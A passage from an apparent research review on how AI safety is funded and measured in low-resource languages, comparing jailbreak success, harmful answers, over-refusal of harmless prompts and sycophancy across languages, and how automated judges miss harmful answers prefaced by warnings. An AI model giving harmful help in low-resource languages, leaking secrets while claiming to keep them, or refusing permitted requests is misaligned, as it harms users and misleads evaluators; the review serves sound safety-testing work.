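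Governments and companies have also funded data and models. South Africa's National Research Foundation helped pay for the text collection and the small language model in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026). Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined a project to build models, according to Whitehead's *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (2026). Google released WAXAL, a collection of speech in 21 languages of sub-Saharan Africa, which Slator's *Academia and Big Tech Building the Core Infrastructure for African Language AI* describes as material for developing speech recognition and synthesis. The European forerunner of LINGUA Africa offered up to $50,000 per project for collecting data, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call*.

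### Money for capability tests

The Lacuna Fund also supported IrokoBench, the test of reasoning and knowledge in African languages. Oracle gave Adelani and colleagues computing credits, Cohere gave them a research grant, and OpenAI and Google gave them credits for running models. Such credits are common in this field, so companies often help pay for tests of their own products. Nothing suggests that the credits changed any scores, but they make some models cheaper to test, which could influence which models researchers choose.

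The Gates Foundation has contributed staff as well as money. Two of its employees helped write *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2024), a six-author paper that produced about a million words of human-translated benchmark data in eight African languages, including Amharic, Bambara and Igbo. Microsoft built PazaBench, which tests speech recognition in dozens of African languages. OpenAI paid for the professional translations in its MMMLU benchmark.

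### Money for safety tests

AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, is the clearest case of a grant that paid for safety work. Mustafa and Wu cite it as an example of how expensive native data is to collect, because it took more than 20 institutions and Lacuna Fund money. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) employed 78 annotators, between three and 11 per language. About 69% of the labelled posts are for training classifiers, 16% are for testing them, and the rest are for adjusting them during development. The grant therefore paid for both training data and a safety test, and outsiders cannot tell how much went to each.

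*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak benchmark in seven African languages, had mostly North American funding. The paper acknowledges funding from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, the Montreal research consortium IVADO and the AI2050 programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave credits. Three of the six authors work at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, including its managing director. The lab is a partner in LINGUA Africa, so at least one funder of African language data also puts staff time into safety tests.

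Mustafa and Wu attribute Singapore's two mixed-language safety benchmarks, RabakBench and SGToxicGuard, partly to government investment in AI safety and partly to the recognised status of Singlish, the local English-based creole. They don't say how much the government spent. They found no comparable benchmark for South Asia or West Africa, where people mix languages just as routinely.

*RTP-LX*, a test of toxic language, came largely from inside Microsoft, and its later version lists many of the company's employees as authors. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, supported a competition in which 320 people submitted attacks on models in African languages. The GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 4,216 of these attacks passed checking. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba account for 69% of those, and Akan for 3%, or about 135. A competition like this can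 be a cheap way to gather attacks, but the sponsor has little control over which languages people choose.

None of these safety projects has a published total budget. All the grants with known amounts are for data, models, tools or services, so it is impossible to say how much anyone spends on safety tests in low-resource languages.

### What the work costs

Wu and colleagues made the only broad estimate of the cost. They audited 2,024 papers and estimated that the multilingual benchmarks published from 2021 to 2024 cost more than $11 million, assuming an average of $0.10 per example. That implies about 110 million examples and an average of roughly $5,400 per paper.

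The $11 million estimate assumes a price of $0.10 an example. At $0.50 it would be $55 million. Ten cents is far too little for a question written from scratch, but too much for an example scraped from a website with its label attached. Datasets with more than 100,000 examples each account for most of the total, and they are the least likely to be handmade. The paper's abstract refers to "tens of millions of dollars", which is hard to reconcile with $11 million. The estimate suggests that the whole field is cheap by the standards of AI development, whichever price is right.

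Microsoft paid the professionals who adapted RTP-LX between $19 and $54 an hour, according to Mustafa and Wu. *RTP-LX* (2024) reports that they had about 1,100 prompts to adapt in each language.

Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 for each machine-translated prompt corrected and adapted, $0.40 for each code-switched prompt and $0.20 for each judgment of a model's answer. A full language has 643 adapted prompts and 343 code-switched ones, so preparing them all once costs about $460. Seven languages would cost roughly $3,100, allowing for the lack of code-switched prompts in Xhosa. That total doubles if both translators for each language worked on every prompt. It also excludes the researchers' salaries, the writing of new prompts in English and the cost of running the models.

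Someone earning $0.50 a prompt would have to finish one every 95 seconds to make $19 an hour. That may be possible when the machine translation is good. In a language that translation software handles badly, correcting a sentence can take as long as writing it, so annotators paid a flat rate per prompt earn less per hour for harder work. Akinode and colleagues say they agreed the rates with the annotators, who had quoted similar prices.

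Some tests, such as MasakhaNER and parts of Global-MMLU, were cheap because people worked on them without pay, and their time doesn't appear in any grant record.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a team wants 3,000 safety prompts in each language, written from the start by native speakers. This is the size of BengaliMoralBench, which 30 Bengali speakers wrote by hand. If a prompt takes ten minutes, the writing takes

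3,000 × 10 minutes = 30,000 minutes = 500 hours

At the RTP-LX rates of $19 to $54 an hour, 500 hours of work costs $9,500 to $27,000. The table extends this estimate to 50 languages and adds the costs of checking prompts and grading answers. It assumes that a second speaker spends two minutes checking each prompt, and that three people grade every answer at TukaBench's rate of $0.20.

| Task | One language | 50 languages |
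|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompts | $9,500–27,000 | $475,000–1.35 million |
| Checking the prompts | $1,900–5,400 | $95,000–270,000 |
| Grading one model's answers | $1,800 | $90,000 |

The ten-minute figure is a guess, and the writing cost changes in proportion to it. Local pay may also be well outside the RTP-LX range, which comes from professionals in 28 languages. Recruitment, training, management and support for people who spend weeks reading violent or abusive text would add to the total.

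Machine translation is far cheaper than native writing. GPT-5-mini could translate 3,000 existing English prompts into one language for about $13, at the price Al Sahili and colleagues projected. Even the low estimate for native writing is more than 700 times that. A team that has promised to cover many languages on a small grant will have a strong reason to use machine translation.

Grading is the only cost in the table that recurs, though it looks like the smallest. Grading ten models in 50 languages would cost $900,000, and new models would have to be graded as developers release them. Automated judges would avoid most of this expense, but they are less reliable in low-resource languages. Akinode and colleagues compromised by having people grade a sample of 1,500 answers, which would cost $900 at $0.20 per answer for each of three graders. Grants for a fixed project are much better suited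 to writing a test than to running it every year.

### Do funders' priorities explain the gap?

One explanation for the shortage of safety tests is that funders prefer to pay for other things, and the costs give this some support. Writing prompts in 50 languages would cost between 10% and 27% of the Gates Foundation's single grant to Masakhane, and the cost for one language would fit within LINGUA Africa's smallest funding category. At these prices, lack of money can't be the only reason a language like Hausa has so few safety tests.

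Mustafa and Wu observe that native-authored tests tend to appear where institutions have invested. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Their examples, Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, are all national languages with very many speakers and established universities, and these advantages could attract investment and also produce tests without the investment causing the tests. Mustafa and Wu also start from languages that already have tests. Finding out whether investment leads to tests would require starting from languages that received money and counting how many later got a test.

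Chichewa could show whether general investment in a language leads to safety tests. It has attracted an unusual amount of money in 2026, nearly all of it apparently for data and applications. If Chichewa still has few safety tests in a few years compared with similar languages that received less money, general investment is evidently not enough, and funders would have to pay for safety tests specifically. For now, Chichewa's inclusion in TukaBench is due more to research funding in Canada than to any of the projects in Malawi.

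A shortage of qualified people, rather than of money, could plausibly explain the lack of tests. Muhammad and colleagues could not find annotators for African languages on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, the usual websites for hiring them, so they recruited and trained native speakers themselves, with a lead for each language. Akinode and colleagues left out the least-resourced African languages because they needed annotators they could reliably recruit and check. Doubling the grant would not have produced a team of Dahalo speakers by the deadline. Over several years, though, funding can be used to train people and keep them in the field, so the shortage is partly a result of earlier funding decisions.

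The shortage accounts well for languages that have no tests at all. It is a less convincing explanation for languages that have capability tests but hardly any safety tests, because someone who can translate a mathematics problem into Ewe can usually translate a harmful request too. Safety work does have extra obstacles. Akinode and colleagues had to warn annotators about violent and sexual material before they started, and some translation models refuse to translate it. Still, funders' preferences seem most likely to matter in explaining the lack of safety tests. LINGUA Africa's stated priorities were farming, education, health, financial inclusion and public services, so applicants would have had little reason to propose a jailbreak test.

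Publication incentives may also push researchers towards translating tests and covering many languages. Wu and colleagues found that academics build most multilingual benchmarks, and academics need to publish. Reviewers may be more impressed by a test in 30 languages than by a careful one in Fon, though no one seems to have measured this, for example by comparing acceptance rates. AfriHate appeared at a major conference, so work on African languages can be published, but it covered 15 languages rather than one.

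Small markets probably influence companies more than foundations. A developer with few paying customers who write Wolof has little commercial reason to test its model in Wolof. Speakers' income may matter more than their number, which would fit the weak link that Occhini and colleagues found between speakers and models. Foundations exist partly to pay for what markets neglect, so their choices need another explanation. Companies may also run many tests that they never publish, so the public record may understate their spending.

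These explanations can all be true, and public records are too incomplete to show how much each one matters. Acknowledgements are unreliable even as lists of funders. The published version of *AFRIHATE* credits a Nigerian government scheme for AI research that the earlier version leaves out. The most useful missing evidence is in the funders' files. If dozens of the 800 teams that applied to LINGUA Africa proposed safety tests and were turned down, the funders' priorities are a large part of the problem. If almost nobody proposed one, the shortage begins before funders make their decisions, and depends on who is trained to do this work and what they think a funder will support.

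## Controlled comparisons of harmful answers across languages

In most studies that measure safety in low-resource languages, researchers take a set of harmful requests, usually in English, and have people or software translate them into several languages. They send every version to the same model and grade each answer as harmful or not. Since the requests and the model stay the same, any difference in the attack success rate between English and Swahili should come from the language.

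In practice, faulty translations and unreliable automated judges can create a gap between languages or hide one.

Researchers deal with translation quality in different ways. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) includes a five-point scale for people to rate how faithfully a translated test prompt keeps its English meaning. A 3 means the wording is clumsy but the harmful intent is still recognisable, and a 2 means errors change or obscure the meaning. A model that gives a harmless answer to a prompt rated 2 may simply have misunderstood the request. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines translated and adapted prompts with material from native sources, for a total of 45,000 entries in 12 languages.

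### The first comparisons

This work began in 2023 with the discovery that GPT-4's refusals weakened in low-resource languages, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. Other native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target of more than 97% correct. The paper classed languages with more than 1% of Common Crawl as high-resource and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource. The table shows the share of requests that drew harmful answers without any jailbreak.

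| Languages | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource: Arabic, Korean, Thai | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource: Bengali, Javanese, Swahili | 14.9% | 10.2% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave about three times as many harmful answers in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Much of ChatGPT's difference came from Bengali, where its rate was 28.3%. Its average for Javanese and Swahili was 8.3%, which is lower than its medium-resource average. GPT-4's result depended less on Bengali, where its rate was 12.7%, compared with an average of 8.9% in the other two languages.

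*All Languages Matter* tests models with XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages. Thirteen of its 14 sets of prompts came from a Chinese dataset, from which the researchers removed items specific to China. Professional proofreaders changed 15.5% of the Google translations in a first round and another 3.4% in a second, so an unchecked version would have contained many faulty prompts. All four models, which date from 2023, gave harmful answers more often on average in the other languages than in English. Bengali, Hindi and Japanese had the highest rates. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of text can't explain the whole pattern.

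### Averages and worst languages

Yong and colleagues, who surveyed multilingual safety research, converted XSafety's results into safety scores by subtracting the percentage of unsafe answers from 100. The table shows the three models that XSafety tested in all ten languages.

| Model | English | Average of ten languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.56 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
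| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.17 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.32 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

ChatGPT was safer on average than PaLM-2, a Google model, but PaLM-2 was safer when each model was judged by its worst language. A hospital in Dhaka choosing between them would care more about the Bengali scores, which were 78.1 for PaLM-2 and 62.6 for ChatGPT. An average can also hide very poor results in one language. Vicuna, an open model, had a mediocre average of 69.32 but gave unsafe answers to more than four out of five Bengali prompts.

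An average also depends on which languages the researchers picked. If they had used Italian instead of Bengali, all three averages would probably have been higher, with no change in the models. The worst score is the lowest of several imprecise measurements, so it tends to be a little too low by chance, and adding languages can lower it but not raise it. The clearest solution is to publish the result for every language.

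In MultiJail, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to an average of 6.0% of requests across the nine added languages, but 27.3% of the requests drew a harmful answer in at least one of them. The average describes the risk to ordinary users, who mostly stay in their own language, while the higher figure is more relevant to deliberate misuse.

### How precise the rates are

The rate for one language in MultiJail comes from 315 answers. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n answers is

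margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 10% of 315 answers are harmful, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 315) = 0.033

or about 3.3 percentage points either way. The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 6.7% to 13.3%, and a language that scores 8% is not clearly safer than one that scores 10%.

The main MultiJail result, a 6.6-point difference between GPT-4's rates of harmful answers in high- and low-resource languages, is larger than its margin of error. Each group has 945 answers, but they come from translations of the same 315 requests, so they are not fully independent. Even if three translations of a request provided no more information than one, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points.

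This margin covers only chance variation in the sample of requests, not grading errors, which more requests would not remove. In XSafety, people checked 1,400 of ChatGPT's judgments and found 88.5% of them correct. A judge that misgrades about one answer in nine can't reliably separate a model with 2% harmful answers from one with 4%.

### Newer models

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compared six models in ten languages, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, two English collections. The table shows the rates for plain requests, with the low-resource figure averaged over Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

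| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, low-resource | AdvBench, English | AdvBench, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 36.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 40.2% | 3.7% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 49.7% | 1.7% | 40.3% |

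The four open models were much less safe in the low-resource languages, while the closed models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, had little or no gap. On HarmBench, English tied with Swahili as Claude's least safe language, but the counts were very small. Claude's 6.0% in English was 12 harmful answers, and its 1.5% in Bengali was three. On AdvBench, Claude gave two harmful answers out of 520 in English and eight in Swahili. These results suggest that Claude had no large gap on these requests, but they don't establish that English was its weak point.

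GPT-4o graded the answers, and native speakers labelled 100 answers in each language except Swahili to check its grades. The team had not found a Swahili speaker, so the Swahili rates are the least certain.

Akinode and colleagues tested more recent models on TukaBench. Their main results cover 16 models and leave out Xhosa, for which some data were missing. The table shows six of the models and the average of all 16. Where the harmful and refused shares add up to less than 100%, the remaining answers were neither harmful nor refusals, often because the model seemed not to understand the request.

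| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1% | 15.6% | 64.8% | 75.5% |
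| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% |

The average share of harmful answers hardly differs between English and the African languages, whereas MultiJail found a threefold gap. Ten models gave more harmful answers in the African languages and six gave fewer. Refusals fell more consistently, with 14 of the 16 models refusing less often in the African languages. Two models from the same company can behave very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, gave more than twice as many harmful answers in the African languages as in English, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer.

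Haiku also refused fewer of TukaBench's harmless requests, with refusals falling from 41% in English to about 24% in the African languages, so some of its overall drop has little to do with whether a request is harmful. Elsewhere, the drop may be more specific to harmful requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately and found that models often answered both in lower-resource languages. This suggests that the models could still follow instructions but failed to decline the harmful ones.

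TukaBench used GPT-4.1 as an automated judge, and its verdicts matched the majority of three native speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Differences of a few points between languages in the TukaBench rates could therefore come from the judge.

### Literal and localised requests

TukaBench includes 100 harmful requests in two forms, literal translations and localised versions. The literal translations keep the Western names and institutions of the English originals. For the localised versions, native speakers adapted the English text to African settings, and translators then adjusted it further for each language. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with the figures for African languages averaged over all seven.

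| Model | Literal, English | Literal, African | Localised, English | Localised, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32.1% | 17% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 19.3% | 12% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15.0% | 23% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 2.9% | 7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4.4% | 11% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 8.0% | 20% | 9.3% |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests made only of translations underestimate the risk of using a model in Africa. The higher rates for localised requests support this. But localisation also raised the rates in English, and by more than in the African languages for every model in the table except GPT-5.2. The gap between English and the African languages shrank from 12 points to five for GPT-4o, and from 19 to eight for DeepSeek. Literal translations thus seem to underestimate how often models give harmful answers in any language,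 and to exaggerate the difference between languages.

One possible reason is that the English originals come from JailbreakBench, a well-known public benchmark. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, to refuse those exact requests, and this training would work best in English. The localised requests may also be less obviously harmful. Akinode and colleagues note that they contain more detail than the originals and are not equivalent to them. With 100 requests, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points, so the results for any single language are very imprecise.

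The benchmark also has 343 new requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English, drawing on harms known in African countries. Before translation, the team removed any that GPT-5.2 easily refused. This makes the test harder, but it also leaves only requests on which at least one model's English safety training is weak. The selection raises the English rates, especially GPT-5.2's, so the new requests are a poor basis for comparing English with other languages or GPT-5.2 with other models. The average rate fell slightly in each of six models when these requests were code-switched.

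### Refusals and harmful answers

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) reported some of the highest attack success rates for low-resource languages in *Minionese*. They translated 385 AdvBench requests with Google Translate and produced three altered versions of each. The benchmark covers 18 languages in four tiers, from Tier 1 (such as English and Chinese) to Tier 4 (Yoruba, Zulu, Guaraní, Javanese and Scottish Gaelic). With the unaltered translations, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded about 8% of the time on average in Tier 1, but 97% of the time in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

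These rates are high partly because the team counted an answer as a successful attack unless the judge classified it as a refusal. Software removed answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent Yoruba answer that had nothing to do with the request would still count. Atil and colleagues put irrelevant or incoherent answers in a separate category. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B on AdvBench requests in Swahili, and the attack success rate was 96% in *Minionese* and 36% in Atil and colleagues' study. The requests and translations were not identical, but the counting rule is the most likely reason for a difference this large.

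Ifebi and colleagues also describe a sharp change in behaviour between Tiers 2 and 3. Llama mostly refused in 75% of cases in Tier 2 but 31% in Tier 3. Qwen's rate fell from 88% to 50%, and Aya Expanse 8B's from 75% to 31%. The percentages appear to count combinations of a language and a version rather than individual requests. Each of these tiers has four languages in four versions, so 31% is five of 16 combinations. A different choice of four languages could easily make the change look gradual.

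The results for Aya are also hard to reconcile with one another. The paper reports that Aya complied in 95% of cases in Tier 4, but it also reports an average attack success rate of about 35% on plain translations in that tier, and zero for one altered version in both Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic. The general rise in harmful answers from high- to low-resource languages fits the results of Atil and colleagues for small open models, but the evidence for a sudden threshold is much weaker.

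Counting only harmful answers can mislead in the opposite direction, by making models seem more careful in lower-resource languages than they are. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. The drop came with a rise in answers that failed to do the task at all, from 8.2% to 22.0%, while refusals stayed near 25%. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals in African languages, also points out that a model may appear to refuse and still supply harmful information.

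### The same verdict in every language

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) examined whether models treat the same prompt alike in different languages. They wrote 500 English prompts, 125 of them harmless, on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Nepali. Reviewers checked 720 of the translations and replaced 28. Ten models answered every prompt, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

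A model's answers received the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe this as a severe failure of consistency, but the measure is extremely strict. Suppose that each language had an independent 85% chance of getting a prompt's usual label. The chance that all 12 would get it is

0.85¹² ≈ 0.14

or about 14%. A model can therefore be fairly consistent from one language to the next and still fail this test for most prompts.

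The labels also make agreement harder to reach. If a model gives a harmless explanation in Hindi and declines in Odia, the change from "safe" to "refusal" counts as a disagreement, though neither answer is dangerous. The guidelines define an appropriate refusal as safe, so two identical refusals could get different labels. The judge also makes mistakes, and its agreement with people on the 3,000 answers they checked was 0.64 (kappa). A looser measure gives a less extreme result. Among prompts that counted as harmful in English, 63.3% also received a harmful label in most of the other languages.

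The differences between models are easier to interpret. The share of unsafe answers was 1.0% for Grok-3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 49.5% for the small Qwen1.5. Part of Qwen's figure probably reflects poor answers rather than dangerous ones. Only 4.6% of its answers counted as safe, although a quarter of the prompts were harmless. The guidelines count misleading statements as unsafe, so a badly wrong answer to a simple factual question could be marked unsafe.

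Answers in Hindi and Marathi were safe more often than those in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, where refusals and ambiguous answers were more common. Some models also refused harmless prompts. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

### Agreement with users' opinions

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* covers 38 languages, more than any of the other comparisons, but it instead measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. For each opinion, the researchers prepared one reply that endorsed it and one that disagreed or declined. They recorded which reply the model assigned the higher probability, averaged over the reply's tokens to reduce the effect of length. The table shows how often six open models favoured the agreeing reply.

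| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent from instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which is designed for Indian languages, performed almost the same in high-resource languages as in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Both models did worse in the third group, which includes Burmese, Khmer and Lao, so a model can do well in some low-resource languages but not others.

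The method avoids the problem of grading badly written answers, because the model writes nothing. But a model that understood neither reply would choose at random and favour the agreeing one about half the time. Ignorance of the language could therefore explain rates that rise from around 25% towards 50%, even if the model had no particular tendency to agree. It also fits the finding that the gap was about as large for neutral topics, such as technology, as for dangerous ones, such as drug use. It can't easily explain why several models favoured the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao.

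The researchers tested only models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, partly because the method requires probabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully provide. A model's preference for a ready-made reply is also only indirect evidence of what it would write to a user.

### Defences in other languages

Early attempts to close the gap had some success. In the XSafety study, instructing ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language cut unsafe answers in the other languages by 42%. Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on multilingual safety examples generated by a language model, which lowered its average rate of harmful answers outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%. They found that making the model safer also made it somewhat less useful.

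Atil and colleagues tested a defence in which the model checks its own answer for harm. The table shows the share of harmful answers to plain HarmBench requests before and after they added this check, calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 → 0.0 | 8.0 → 0.0 | 5.5 → 0.5 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 → 6.5 | 38.0 → 29.5 | 33.0 → 17.0 | 49.5 → 34.5 |
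| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 → 11.5 | 54.0 → 59.5 | 45.0 → 30.0 | 50.0 → 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 → 27.5 | 44.5 → 36.0 | 17.0 → 3.0 | 47.5 → 36.0 |

The check nearly eliminated harmful answers from GPT-4o, but made the two smallest models in the table less safe in English. Atil and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more from the check because they follow instructions better. Someone who tested it only on Qwen2.5 7B in English would have rejected it, although it made that model safer in all three low-resource languages. Llama 3.1 70B became safer in every language, but still gave harmful answers to about a third of the Telugu requests.

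Relative changes can exaggerate such results when the starting rate is very low. On AdvBench, the check raised the number of harmful answers Qwen gave in English by 1,500%, from three to 48 out of 520.

Jailbreaks change which languages are safest. English was the safest of the ten languages for plain requests but the least safe under one of the two jailbreak methods tested. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest under both methods. Atil and colleagues suggest that models have to know a language well to follow the unusual instructions in a jailbreak. MultiJail showed a weaker version of this pattern in 2023, when adding a jailbreak led to more harmful answers in every language and left only small differences between high- and low-resource languages.

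A model with a defence against jailbreaks can still be more vulnerable in a low-resource language. Under the other jailbreak method, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 15% of HarmBench requests in English and 82% in Bengali. The self-check reduced these rates to 0.5% and 25%, so a developer who tested it only in English would have concluded that it prevented almost all harmful answers.

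## Testing by native speakers

Researchers who compare harmful answers across languages usually translate their prompts from English and use an automated judge for most of the grading. Native speakers who read the prompts and answers find faults that this method misses. For instance, some refusals come from misreading the question, and some answers open with a polite warning and then give the harmful advice.

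### A joint exercise in ten languages

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint testing exercise with official bodies from seven other countries and the European Union. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They call the models A and B and don't say which is which. Testing ran until February 2025, so both models are now old.

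The teams started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. They produced more than 6,000 translations in nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Native speakers checked the translations, then judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

Across the languages, people judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. On privacy, however, the English score was 8 to 14 points below that of the best other language.

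Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest safeguard, especially outside English. Against one model, attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other, the rates were 33% and 23%. The Korean team found 98 cases in which an attack succeeded only in Korean and 29 in which it succeeded only in English, a split that chance alone would almost never produce. As with the unsafe Japanese answers in XSafety, a shortage of digital text can't explain these gaps.

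Many of these attacks try to make a model break an instruction, such as an order to keep a password secret. Real applications usually keep such instructions separate from the user's message, but the teams put both into one message. This may have made the models look easier to attack than they would be in real use. It should matter less for comparisons between languages, since the teams used the same format for every language.

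### What automated translation and grading missed

A fluent translation can still change the test. The Malay version of an English request to "forge" handwriting used a verb that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Translation software kept turning Cantonese into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of its output. Mustafa and Wu report that translation errors in LinguaSafe fell from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay after a language model and then people revised the machine translations.

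The automated judge in the joint exercise disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The rate was 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and at most 5% in the other four languages. These figures appear to combine disagreements about whether an answer was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. The Japanese team published separate counts of the two for one set of prompts.

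| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded in total | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge passed 40 of the 81 unacceptable answers from Model 1 and 19 of the 30 from Model 2. It never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its errors about acceptability made the models look safer. Errors like these can hide a gap between languages. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in English and 20% in Japanese. A judge that catches every harmful answer in English but only half in Japanese would report 10% for both.

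Across all the languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. It could also accept a model's description of its own behaviour without checking it. For example, one model instructed to protect the password "Delta012" told a French user that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012". The judge ruled that the model had kept the password secret.

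Refusals were hard to identify because their form varies. In Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean, the models often avoided a blunt "I cannot", perhaps because their training text reflects local ideas of politeness. The Farsi judge tended to miss a refusal unless it came at the start of the answer. The Swahili judge counted more refusals than people did, but it also missed one that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't". If judges overcount refusals in some languages and undercount them in others, no single correction would work for every language.

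The true disagreement may be larger than these figures show. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict and the model's identity while they graded, and people tend to drift towards an opinion they have seen. A later exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judges and translated their instructions into the language of each task. Newer judges probably make fewer of these mistakes, but researchers can confirm this only by having speakers check a sample in each language.

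### Irrelevant answers that count as safe

The Telugu annotator labelled many answers harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and both models sometimes mixed Telugu and English. When asked for personal information about a named student, one model garbled the name into something like "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School", then refused on privacy grounds. The refusal was appropriate, but the model had not correctly identified whom the question was about.

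Models can also pass a test by mistake in a major language. In one French test, a model told not to discuss space travel had to decode a scrambled English question about a Moon landing. It passed because it wrongly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country. In Telugu, the annotator thought the safest reply to most prompts would have been to admit that the model did not understand the language, but the models almost never did so.

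### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) measures comprehension separately from harm in Yoruba, a tonal language with about 42 million speakers, and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English.

The team prepared 400 English prompts, 100 each on hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing tests and wrote 228 about situations in Nigeria. A Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation of the prompts, and a Pidgin speaker translated them by hand. All the prompts state their harmful purpose openly, without any jailbreak.

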